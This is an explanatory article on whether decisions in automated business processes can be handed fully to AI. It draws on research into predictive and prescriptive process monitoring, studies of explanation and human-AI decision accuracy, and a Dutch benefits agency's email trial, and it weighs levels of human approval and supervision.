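# Can decisions in automated business processes be fully delegated to AI, without human decision makers?

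## Which decisions are at stake, and what full delegation would mean

A business process is a series of tasks that an organisation carries out to reach a result, such as granting a loan, settling an insurance claim or signing up a supplier. In the usual division of labour described in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), participants do the tasks, while a process manager monitors the whole process and starts a redesign when the results disappoint. Machines have long done some of this work, and the paper counts a process as automated as soon as a machine handles one task or one link between two tasks. By that definition, almost every large office has automated processes. But most of the machines carry out choices that people made beforehand, or prepare material for choices that people still make.

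Newer software can forecast how a running case will end, show which facts drove the forecast, propose an action and carry it out. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of such forecasts and explanations with eight process experts. Researchers in the field had envisioned self-optimising processes, in which software changes its own rules or steps in response to results. The paper closes by asking whether the decision tasks in such a process could be "fully delegated to automated tools, bypassing human decision makers", and leaves the answer to future research.

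The question has no single yes-or-no answer, because decisions within a process differ greatly in how far their effects extend, and "full" delegation may or may not include people monitoring the decisions.

### One loan application

*Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints* (Shoush and Dumas, 2021) gives the example of a 25-year-old man who applies for a loan at noon and gets a call from a bank employee at two o'clock. His application is one case. Its recorded steps, each with an activity, a time and the employee responsible, form a trace, and all the traces make up the event log. Some attributes, like his age, stay the same throughout the case, while others, like the employee responsible, change from step to step.

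Shoush and Dumas tested their method on a log from a real Dutch lender, which van Dongen released as *BPI Challenge 2017*. The log contains about 1.2 million events and covers every application that came in through the lender's online system in 2016, with what happened to each until 1 February 2017. *The Interplay Between High-Level Problems and The Process Instances* (2023) reports 31,509 applications and outlines how the bank handles them. The bank assesses the request and, once the documents are complete, either draws up another offer or makes a final decision to accept or deny the application.

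Even a log this large is incomplete. *Guided Interaction Exploration in Artifact-centric Process Models* (2017) describes an earlier log from the same lender, where applications first went through a check that pre-accepted some and declined others immediately. The system did not log the check itself, so analysts can see its result but not the reasons for it.

Predictive monitoring starts from finished cases. The analyst cuts each old trace off after its first event, then after its second, and so on. The analyst then labels each fragment with the case's outcome and converts it into a row of numbers that encodes the applicant's age, how often each activity has occurred so far, and which employees took part. A machine-learning algorithm uses these rows to build a model that estimates the probability that an application still in progress will fail, meaning that the bank cancels it or the client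 turns the offer down. Other models forecast the time a case still needs, its cost, or its next steps.

A probability alone tells a credit officer little about a case, so it often comes with an explanation, usually a list of the case's features with a number for how far each one raised or lowered the forecast. These numbers are easy to misread. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022) used the lender's earlier log to forecast whether the bank would later accept an application. Follow-up calls about incomplete files were among several activities that lowered the forecast, with contributions of −0.50 or −0.60. The bank usually makes these calls after it has accepted the application, when no further acceptance will follow. A credit officer who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the calls hurt an application's chances.

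In the 2017 log, the same kind of call appears to help. *Discovering Process Models that Support Desired Behavior and Avoid Undesired Behavior* (2023) found that 84% of the 15,003 applications with a call about incomplete files ended in the successful state, compared with 28% of the 16,506 without one. This probably doesn't mean the bank should call every applicant. An applicant with an incomplete file has at least begun to send one in, whereas 57% of the applications without a call ended in cancellation, and many of those applicants may have lost interest before there was any file to call about.

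The intervention effect of a phone call is the difference between how a case ends with the call and how the same case would have ended without it. Neither figure measures this effect. Only one of the two endings can be observed, and the other is called the counterfactual outcome. The applicant's interest in the loan is a confounder because it influences both whether he gets a call and whether he signs. In principle, it could produce the whole gap of 56 percentage points even if the calls had no effect.

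Prescriptive monitoring aims to improve the result, so it needs an estimate of that effect. The intervention that Shoush and Dumas consider is an alternative loan offer. In their worked example a failed application costs the bank 20 units and preparing the extra offer costs 1. Three of their cases come out like this:

| Case | Probability of failure | Estimated effect of the extra offer | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Gain |
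|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 lower | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.13 lower | 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.22 lower | 18 | 14.6 | 3.4 |

The gain from a second offer is 20 times its effect, minus 1. The probability of failure cancels out of this calculation, and Shoush and Dumas use it only to screen out applications that will probably succeed anyway (in the example, those with a probability of failure below 0.5). Application E is almost certain to fail, but it gains less from a second offer than application A, which is about as likely to fail as to succeed, because the offer has a smaller effect on E.

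Shoush and Dumas define prescriptive monitoring as techniques that recommend or trigger actions, and the difference determines who decides. If the software recommends actions, a credit officer reads the list and decides what to do. If it triggers them, she receives an instruction to prepare an offer for applicant A. She no longer decides, but the process still depends on her, because the number of free officers limits the number of offers. A bank could therefore delegate all its decisions to software and still employ many people.

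### Four levels of decision

The smallest decision in this business is whether applicant A gets a second offer. Larger decisions are easy to overlook because they enter the calculation as constants. Somebody has to set the threshold at 0.5 and the cost of a failed application at 20. Somebody also had to permit second offers. Van Dongen notes that the lender changed its system between the two logs and that the newer system allows several offers per application.

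| Level | Example from the loan process | What the decision binds |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Does this applicant get a second offer today? | One application |
| Policy | How large must the estimated gain be before any applicant gets one? | All applications, until someone or something changes the rule |
| Redesign | Does the process allow several offers at all? | The steps and their order |
| Goals | Does the bank want more signed loans or fewer bad ones, and how much of one for the other? | Everything above |

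Process researchers use coarser categories. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) separates operational decisions, about running cases from day to day, from tactical decisions about changing the process, which typically take weeks or months to put into effect. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation, which alters one running case without affecting later ones, from evolution, which alters the process logic, model or policy for all later cases. Evolution therefore includes both policy changes and process redesign. It is better to separate these when considering delegation, because a bank might let software adjust a threshold every night but not let it remove a document check.

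A firm can remove people from one level and keep them at the others. The bank's managers might write the rule for second offers themselves and let software apply it to every application without an officer, which removes people only from the case level. Or software might learn the rule from past results and revise it as new ones arrive, while an officer signs each offer but has no say in the rule. Counting signatures seems the wrong way to measure caution, because it would rank the second arrangement as more cautious even though one revision of the rule can affect many applicants.

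Rizzi and colleagues evidently had more than the case level in mind. They suggest that tools could use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards, to learn a policy that maximises an expected gain, though someone must still define what counts as gain.

*AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) describes hypothetical systems that start with a frame, the limits and goals within which the software may act. These systems may later revise their own constraints and goals, as long as they respect the previous frame. Designers can restrict this by fixing which parts of the frame the system may change. For instance, a system for refrigerated transport might accept temperature deviations of up to 10% on its own but have to notify a person of anything larger. The division between human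 and machine decisions then becomes a setting, and choosing that setting is itself a top-level decision.

### Approval, supervision and full delegation

At each of these levels, an organisation can require approval, rely on supervision or delegate fully. Approval means a person must accept each decision before it takes effect. For example, a bank officer must agree to each second offer before the bank sends it. Supervision means the system acts by itself while a person watches the results and can step in, for example by stopping the offers when too many clients turn them down. Full delegation means no person decides, approves or supervises at that level. A manager who rewrites the rule every quarter but cannot intervene in an application in progress has fully delegated the decisions on individual cases but still decides the policy.

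These arrangements correspond roughly to what Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, calls a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

But the same label can mean different things on different scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user of an AI agent, a program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. The agent consults an "approver" only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which is much less often than at every decision. An "observer" can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues call an agent with an observer fully autonomous, but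 by the definitions above it is still under minimal supervision, because someone watches it and can stop it. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa use "autonomous" both ways, writing in one sentence that autonomous systems run a process without human supervision and in the next that humans may act as their supervisors.

Supervision also depends on whether stepping in can still help. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) places the human who supervises without executing at the level where software decides within predefined and reversible limits. In the loan example, a signed offer is hard to reverse, so an officer who spots the error on Friday protects next week's applicants more than this one. Approval can fail when people lose interest in the work and start to rubber-stamp it, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. An officer who accepts every proposal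 unread meets the definition of approval but provides no check on the software.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to get approval before every action, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Improved accuracy may therefore be a reason for a bank to move from approval to full delegation, but the move is still the bank's choice.

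### Automation and autonomy

How software arrives at an action is a separate question from whether a human oversees it. Calvanese and colleagues use "automation" for executing predefined tasks exactly as specified, and "autonomy" for software that perceives its situation, reasons and chooses how to act within set limits. An example of automation is a bot that takes an invoice from an e-mail, extracts the data and enters them into the accounts by fixed rules. As an example of autonomy, Dumas and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that judges whether a loan application is fraudulent by running several machine-learning models and combining their output with domain knowledge.

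Automated and autonomous systems differ in how they handle unforeseen events. An automated system contains all its possible decisions from the start, so it has to halt or ask for human input in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule, as Dumas and colleagues point out. This makes it less independent than it looks in routine operation, but it also gives people a chance to intervene. An autonomous system can carry on, though not necessarily sensibly.

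Either kind can operate under any form of oversight. Fixed rules may decline loan applications without human oversight, and an AI agent may have to ask permission for each step. One system can also combine both kinds. The software of Shoush and Dumas applies a fixed formula to each application, which is automation, but the formula uses effect estimates that a model learned from data. If the bank let the software retrain that model and change its own threshold, the software would set policy autonomously but still apply it mechanically to each case.

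### Why remove people, and why keep them

The most obvious reason to remove people is speed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* estimates that repairing a computer fault takes two to four hours when people do everything by hand and one to five minutes when software acts and people only supervise, though these figures are illustrative orders of magnitude, not measurements. Calvanese and colleagues expect autonomous software to lower costs, ease labour shortages and relieve staff of low-level decisions. Machines may also be more consistent, and Dumas and colleagues (2022) credit software robots with reducing the mistakes people make when bored or exhausted. Feng and colleagues argue that when information is too complex for the user to follow, human intervention may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided.

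One reason to keep human decision makers is that the log may lack facts that matter to a decision. One expert interviewed by Rizzi and colleagues, looking at data on patients with fractures, hesitated to recommend a treatment because the data might omit a confounding factor. It did not include the severity of the fracture, for example, which a doctor in the room would see. A model trained on past cases is also of little help in a situation unlike any of them. Some decisions also need a person to be accountable for them. Dumas and colleagues (2026) give the example of investment advice to private banking customers, where an AI agent may work out the recommendation but a client executive must approve it. The law may require as much or more. Calvanese and colleagues warn that agents may break compliance rules, and the rules they say companies must be able to show they follow include the European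 Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act.

*Business process management (BPM) must evolve to align with agentic AI* (Hill, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 practitioners, who expected AI agents to bring efficiency, better data and better compliance, but also warned of bias, over-reliance and unclear decision-making. These are expectations, as are most of the reasons given in the research papers. Finding out whether a human reviewer catches errors or adds them, and whether the time saved is worthwhile, requires evidence from software used on real cases.

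Ivanov tries to set out in advance how much human involvement different kinds of decisions need. Humans can be left out of quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and those that require high transparency should be left entirely to humans. These categories are reasonable, but the loan process does not fit neatly into any one of them. It produces second offers and refusals at the same speed and in similar numbers, but a wrong refusal deprives the applicant of the loan, while a needless second offer only takes up some of a bank officer's time.

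## Process analysts decide with predictions and explanations

Rizzi and colleagues raised the question of full delegation at the end of a study in which people still made every decision. They wanted to know whether process experts understand the explanations that come with a forecast, and whether the explanations help them choose an action. The software forecast how a case would end but did not propose an action, so the experts had more to do than people who approve proposed actions.

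### Eight experts and two invented processes

All eight experts knew business process management, and four also had expertise in machine learning. Each spent 68 to 109 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while working through a series of plots. The researchers made up the processes, partly because few organisations used predictive monitoring yet, and partly because experts would have drawn on their existing knowledge of a real process.

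In the medical process, a hospital treats patients with fractures, and the model predicts whether a patient will recover quickly. The main decision is whether to prescribe rehabilitation. In the banking process, staff trace an account owner's heirs before closing the account, and the model predicts whether the request will go through or end up in credit collection, which is slow and expensive. The experts had to decide whether the bank should carry out an optional risk assessment.

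The analysts saw three kinds of plot. The first shows how much each feature of a case contributed to its latest forecast. The second tracks these contributions from event to event, showing whether a feature matters throughout or only for a moment. The third shows, for each value of a feature, how many past cases had that value and what share of them ended well.

### How to read a SHAP plot

The contributions in the first two plots are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. The method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, it divides the difference between the forecast for this case and the average forecast into these contributions.

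Take an invented patient who is elderly and has no rehabilitation. Suppose the model gives these probabilities of a quick recovery, depending on which of the two facts it has:

| Facts available to the model | Probability of quick recovery |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average patient) | 0.60 |
| Age only | 0.50 |
| No rehabilitation only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If age is added first, it lowers the forecast by 0.10, and the missing rehabilitation lowers it by another 0.30. In the opposite order, each fact lowers it by 0.20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives −0.15 for age and −0.25 for the missing rehabilitation. These add up to −0.40, the change from 0.60 to 0.20. The plot would show two bars pointing left, with the longer one for the missing rehabilitation.

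The bar compares this patient with an average over all patients, including some who had rehabilitation, so it doesn't show that rehabilitation would raise her chances by 0.25. Even a new forecast with only that fact changed would only describe how patients with rehabilitation have tended to fare, and they may differ from her in other ways. One of the eight experts saw a value of −0.15 for missing rehabilitation and wondered whether prescribing it would change the value to +0.85, but the plot doesn't support that either.

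A literal reading of an explanation can be badly wrong, as with the follow-up calls about incomplete loan files. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* describes a commercial tool in which reworking a file after an error lowered the forecast cost of closing a bank account by an average of €2.99. Read literally, this would mean that errors save money. Twenty users scored 86% on average across 18 tasks with this tool, but they only had to find and interpret what was on the screen, not make any decisions.

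### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Rizzi and colleagues' experts mostly found the plots easy to use, but somewhat less useful than they were easy to use. Several reached the correct decision through faulty reasoning. In one task, four of them looked only at the last point in the plot of contributions over time because they assumed later forecasts are more accurate. Rizzi and colleagues attributed their correct answers to coincidence. An auditor who checked only the decisions would have missed the faulty reasoning.

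The experts with machine-learning training were more reluctant to decide. They repeatedly pointed out that the plots show correlations, and they wanted a domain expert to make the final decision. One of them refused part of the tasks ("I can't make any recommendations") and suggested collecting more data or running randomised trials. The other four experts were more willing to recommend an action, often based on their own general knowledge. With eight people, it is hard to tell what caused the difference, and in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Rizzi and colleagues group them by experience with predictive process monitoring instead. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* also describes people responding differently to the same output. When 140 US executives received identical AI advice about an investment, some types of decision maker committed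 up to 18% more money than others.

The patients in the study were fictional and had no real outcomes, so a decision counted as correct if it matched the answer the researchers expected. For the patient with a slow forecast and a negative bar for missing rehabilitation, they expected a recommendation to prescribe rehabilitation. They reasoned that its absence was causing the slow recovery. The reluctant expert rejected this inference and seems to have had the better argument.

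In the medical scenario, four of the experts said their choice might depend on the severity of the injury, which was not recorded. The process requires rehabilitation for every patient who has surgery, so the patients with rehabilitation probably include many of the worst fractures. Comparing them with the other patients would make rehabilitation look less helpful than it is. The experts noticed this confounder without help from the plots.

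The analysts also asked for information that the software could have supplied. Seven of the eight wanted to know which actions were open to them, and one needed a reminder that doing nothing was an option. Six would look at the cost of the risk assessment before deciding whether to make it compulsory. Four asked for what-if analysis, using either similar finished cases or a simulation of the rest of the current case. Rizzi and colleagues are wary of what-if analysis, citing earlier research in which such tools gave people an illusion of control. Using similar finished cases would also reintroduce severity as a confounder, unless the hospital had started to record it.

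The experts were essentially asking for the intervention effect, which a forecast does not include. Newer explanation methods don't necessarily provide it either. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) identifies which events in a case were responsible for the model's forecast, and its explanations are shorter and more stable than those of the alternatives tested. But knowing which events led the model to forecast a slow recovery does not establish what would speed up the recovery.

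These requests support arguments both for and against delegation. Once somebody has listed the options and estimated their costs and effects, choosing among them is mostly arithmetic, which software can do without an analyst. A better reason to keep a person is that they may know about an injury that nobody has entered into the system. However, the study had no arm in which the software decided alone and no outcomes to compare, so it cannot show how much such knowledge helped or whether the experts would have decided better or worse than the software.

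### Loan decisions with a 96% or a 63% label

A later experiment comes closer to such a comparison. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) added made-up ages, incomes and credit scores to the Dutch lender's 2017 log and trained a model on it. They then asked 179 people, mostly students and online recruits, to accept or reject four loan applications. Each person decided once after seeing the model's forecast and again after seeing an explanation.

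The researchers told half the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate. Both groups saw forecasts from the same model, which was actually 85% accurate. The explanation came in one of three styles: a list of the most important features, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have flipped the forecast. Two of the four forecasts were right and two were wrong, so a participant who always followed the model would score 2, which is also the average score from tossing a coin.

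| Stated accuracy | Explanation style | Correct before explanation | Correct after | Agreed with the model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Important features | 2.14 | 2.21 | 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.41 |
| 63% | Important features | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.48 |

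People agreed with the model about three times out of four, although it was right only half the time. Before seeing any explanation, those with the 96% label got 0.26 fewer answers right than those with the 63% label (p = 0.026), which Chae and colleagues attribute to overreliance. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Most of the gap comes from one group that scored 1.70, although the researchers had so far treated it exactly like the other two groups with the same label. Without that group, the gap shrinks to about 0.1.

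The paper's main finding on explanation styles is that counterfactual explanations improved decisions, above all in the group with the 63% label. Participants liked this style least and preferred the rules, which did not significantly improve their decisions. But the figures for the most improved group are inconsistent. Its participants agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 of the four cases, so they must have accepted at least 1.48 of the two wrong forecasts on average. They could then have answered at most 2.52 cases correctly, but the paper reports 2.84. Either one of these averages or the description of the cases must be wrong.

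Five of the six groups had consistent figures, and these five scored close to or above 2 out of 4. The model would have scored 2, because half the forecasts in the test were wrong by design. Any test with so many wrong forecasts makes reviewers look better against the model than they would on typical applications, where 85% of forecasts are right and the model would get about 3.4 out of four. Each group's two averages can also be used to calculate how often its members accepted right forecasts and rejected wrong ones. The group with the 63% label and a list of features, for instance, accepted 90% of the right forecasts and rejected 32% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would decide about 82% of typical applications correctly. The same calculation gives between 71% and just under 85% for the five groups with consistent figures, so none of them would beat the model. However, four applications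 are a very small sample, and trained credit officers might do better than people who finished the survey in about ten minutes.

### Does a person improve on the model?

Outside process research, many experiments have compared a person alone, a model alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores so that experiments with different scales can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27).

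The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's 73%. The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI.

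These experiments mostly predate current AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappears in newer evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. The pattern is nearly the same, with combinations of people and AI showing an effect of 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of the two. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Since the agents accept only peer-reviewed experiments, the AI systems tested are generally older than those now on the market. Combinations did better when person and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test.

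Suppose a reviewer changes a model's forecast only when she disagrees with it. Her decisions will be more accurate than the model's if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and less accurate if she introduces more than she corrects. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this and applies it to seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists classified knee scans with a simulated AI. They kept a correct judgement against the AI's wrong one in 202 cases, but kept a wrong judgement against its correct one in 238. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

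Clinicians working with AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. The clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. The largest gain was in a study of only seven orthopaedists and twelve X-rays, where the combination reached 88% accuracy, compared with 79% for the clinicians alone and 78% for the AI alone. A reviewer can still add something to a strong model if she recognises enough cases where a fact the model doesn't account for makes its prediction wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, when a broken leg will keep him at home.

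People seem to be bad at taking advice, not only at the tasks themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. When a person had disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the person switched to the right answer only 34% of the time after seeing its advice. The paper proposes instead letting a person and the AI judge each case separately, and calling in a second person, who sees neither answer, if they disagree. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. This procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, the second person caught fewer of the AI's errors than people with advice did, and was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. Where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap but did not close it.

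Explanations may work better when people also learn how their cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants this feedback. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain over the better of person and AI alone (0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero), while explanations without it were associated with a loss (−0.31). No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies might explain this. Good feedback is also harder to get in a bank than in a laboratory, because a credit officer who overrules the model and refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

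Knowledge missing from the data, such as the severity of a fracture, can make a difference in practice, but apparently not for everyone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at identifying what mattered in the additional information they had. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, advisers received alerts about students at risk and decided for themselves how to help. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tested whether the advisers' choices were related to later results even among students whom the algorithm could not tell apart. On this basis they estimate that about two in three interventions were "plausibly" targeted with knowledge the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles that came up in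 a meeting. Passing the test is necessary for such expertise but doesn't prove it. Students in the programme graduated more often than those with ordinary advising, but both groups had human advisers, so the trial can't show how well software would have chosen the interventions by itself.

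## A Dutch benefits agency acts on accurate predictions without effect

The advisers at Georgia State could choose a different response for each student. In 2017 UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, instead sent the same email to everyone its model flagged as likely to make a costly mistake on a form. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (Dees, de Leoni and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model identified these people reasonably well but that the email did not significantly reduce overpayments.

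Recipients may earn some money on top of their benefits, but must report their "social security wages" to UWV on a monthly form. These wages are neither gross salary nor take-home pay. People paid every four weeks receive two payments in one month of the year, and often forget the second. Those still waiting for a payslip have to estimate. A mistake on the June form is typically found in August, after UWV has paid benefits for June and July, and UWV then asks for the excess back.

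This happens to about 12,000 of some 300,000 recipients each month, or 4%, according to Dees, de Leoni and colleagues (2021) in *Accurate Predictions, Invalid Recommendations*. These people usually owe a few hundred euros, which they may not have. Warning every recipient every month would have been expensive, and managers feared that people would stop paying attention to UWV's messages.

### Finding the people at risk

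Dees and colleagues trained the model on a log of about 5 million events from 73,153 people whose benefits had ended between July 2015 and July 2017. It used the number of times each activity had occurred so far, the person's age, gender and marital status, and details of the lost job, such as the sector and type of contract. They trained separate models for people in their first month of benefits, their second and so on, which generally worked better than a single model.

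The 10% of people with the highest scores accounted for 19% of all overpayments, about twice as many as a random 10% would. Since the average overpayment rate is 4%, about 7.6% of this group received too much in a given month. Such predictions are good enough for targeting a cheap email, but calling them "accurate" overstates their quality.

UWV emailed everyone with a score above 0.8. Among those who opened the email, only about 6.5% had an overpayment in the following month, far below the 80% that the score might suggest. The training data marked a case as positive if it contained an overpayment at any time, while the trial counted only the next month, which may partly explain the gap. The scores can rank people by risk, but UWV could not have used them as probabilities in a cost calculation.

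### Choosing the email

Fifteen employees and two team managers chose the action without the model. In three brainstorming sessions, they came up with three types of intervention. UWV could help people before they filled in the form, have an employee check the form and contact the person about errors, or ask the last employer to supply wage data sooner. UWV was short of staff and could test only one idea. The group chose the first because, in their experience, people who get help with the form make fewer mistakes.

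They then chose email over a letter or a phone call to keep costs low. The email explained the topics that employees thought caused the most mistakes and linked to pages on UWV's website. It went out just before the end of the month, so that people could read it before filling in their next form.

After the trial, one of those involved said that people make "almost no mistakes" once someone has talked them through the form. Dees and colleagues quote this to show how far subjective feelings can be from the facts, but the trial is not evidence against the claim. The staff's experience came from conversations, and UWV tested an email instead because it was cheaper. The claim may well be wrong, since nobody seems to have compared people who got such help with similar people who didn't.

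Dees and colleagues suggest that a letter or a call might have worked better. There is some evidence against letters. In another Dutch trial, described in OECD's *Reporting a change in income to Benefits Unit*, a revised UWV letter and an extra web page did not significantly improve the reporting of income changes to a different office. Personal contact has worked better at UWV, though for a different purpose. Vervliet and Heyma (2022), in *Langetermijneffecten van persoonlijke dienstverlening in WW*, found that personal service helped unemployed people find work significantly more often than UWV's basic service did. But calls would cost much more than emails. If about 7% of the people on the list are heading for an overpayment, UWV would have to make about 14 calls for each overpayment it prevented, even if every call worked.

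### A gap of 0.2 percentage points

The trial ran from August to October 2017 and covered 86,850 cases at UWV's Amsterdam branch. UWV used the system on 35,812 of them and handled the rest as usual. It sent an email in all 6,747 cases with scores above 0.8. Recipients never opened the message in 2,682 of these cases and clicked on a link in only 294.

| Group | Cases | Share with an overpayment |
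|---|---|---|
| Control group | 51,038 | 4.0% |
| Experimental group | 35,812 | 3.8% |
| Opened the email but did not click | 3,771 | 6.2% |
| Clicked on a link | 294 | 10.9% |

Dees and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the intervention was ineffective, but the email could only have affected its recipients, who made up less than a fifth of the experimental group. A gap of 0.2 points among 35,812 cases is about 72 overpayments. If the email prevented all 72, it lowered the rate among the 6,747 recipients by about 1 percentage point, from perhaps 7.5% to 6.5%. Given rounding alone, the actual gap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, which corresponds to a reduction of 0.5 to 1.6 points among recipients.

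The difference could also be due to chance. If the email did nothing, two groups of this size would still differ by 0.2 points or more about 13% of the time, so the result is not significant by the usual standard of 5%. The 95% range for the effect on recipients runs from a slight increase in overpayments to a reduction of about 2.4 points, or around a third of their overpayments. The trial therefore did not settle whether the email worked. If the gap of 0.2 points were real and held nationwide, the email would spare about 600 people a month from having to repay money, at almost no cost.

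Even these ranges may be too narrow, because some people may have been counted up to three times. The overall rate in the three-month trial was the same as UWV's usual monthly rate, which suggests that a "case" was one person in one month.

Dees and colleagues describe computing scores only for the experimental group. If they had also scored the control group, they could have better measured the effect by comparing the 6,747 high-risk cases that got an email with roughly 9,600 that did not. The margin of error on the effect would have shrunk from about 1.4 points to about 0.8, so a reduction of 1 point would probably have been distinguishable from chance.

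All of this assumes that UWV divided the cases at random. Dees and colleagues call the trial an A/B test, which normally means random assignment, and write that they controlled other factors as far as the business environment allowed. But neither the 2019 report nor the 2021 chapter explains how the customers "were split into two groups". If the groups came from different teams or parts of the city, one might have contained more people with side jobs. That difference could have produced the whole gap of 0.2 points or hidden a larger effect.

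### The people who clicked

The people who looked for more information had the highest rate in the table, at 10.9%. The 2021 chapter remarks that reading it "seemed to increase the chances of error!" and suggests that the linked pages may have been confusing. The rate comes from about 32 people, and the kind of people who clicked probably explains most of it. More than three quarters of them had other income to report, and half had already had an overpayment. People with complicated forms make more mistakes and have more reason to look for help. Dees and colleagues mention the first of these points but leave open whether the email was counterproductive.

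The misreading seems to have spread to *Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Kubrak, Milani and colleagues, 2021), which cites the UWV trial for the claim that contacting customers to prevent a complaint may make a complaint more likely. The trial did not measure complaints. UWV calls its demands for repayment "reclamations", which may have caused the confusion. The only figure in the trial that resembles this effect is the 10.9%.

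Checking the log to see whether people who received help with the form had fewer overpayments would have had the same problem, because it would have compared people who needed help with people who didn't. As with rehabilitation for the worst fractures, the comparison could have made even very effective help look harmful. Dees and colleagues nevertheless draw the lesson that they could have done this check beforehand and avoided a trial that was "destined to fail".

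### Would software have chosen better?

Human decisions were the weakest part of the system at UWV. The model predicted accurately, but staff chose an untested intervention based on their experience and a tight budget. Dees and colleagues conclude that software should learn from past cases which intervention works best for each person.

Automating the process further would have achieved nothing. Most of the work on individual cases was already automatic. The model computed the scores, a fixed threshold determined who was on the list and a bulk-mail tool sent the message. Dees and colleagues don't mention anyone reviewing individual names, and a reviewer would probably not have helped. An employee who had to approve each email would have seen a person with an elevated risk and a harmless message, and would have had no reason to refuse. If there was a mistake, it was the policy of sending this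 email to anyone.

Monitoring the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The predictions look as accurate as before if the email has no effect, and less accurate if it works well, because many people with high scores then avoid an overpayment. UWV had reason to doubt its policy only because it had kept a control group.

Even if the message was good, UWV may also have targeted the wrong people. Kubrak and colleagues note that most methods act when a predicted risk exceeds a threshold, although the action may not address the cause. Half of those who clicked had already had to repay money once, so they presumably knew the form was tricky. An explanation of the basics might have helped a newcomer with a lower score more. UWV could not have known from the predictions alone whom the message would help.

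Two of the UWV researchers soon tried to automate the choice of action. *Design and Evaluation of a Process-aware Recommender System based on Prescriptive Analytics* (De Leoni, Dees and Reulink, 2020) describes a system built for a Dutch company that helps unemployed people find work. For each client, the software lists the next steps that people with similar histories have taken, forecasts the chance of finding a job after each one and recommends the step with the best forecast. It can also show several of the best options, and the company's staff make the final choice.

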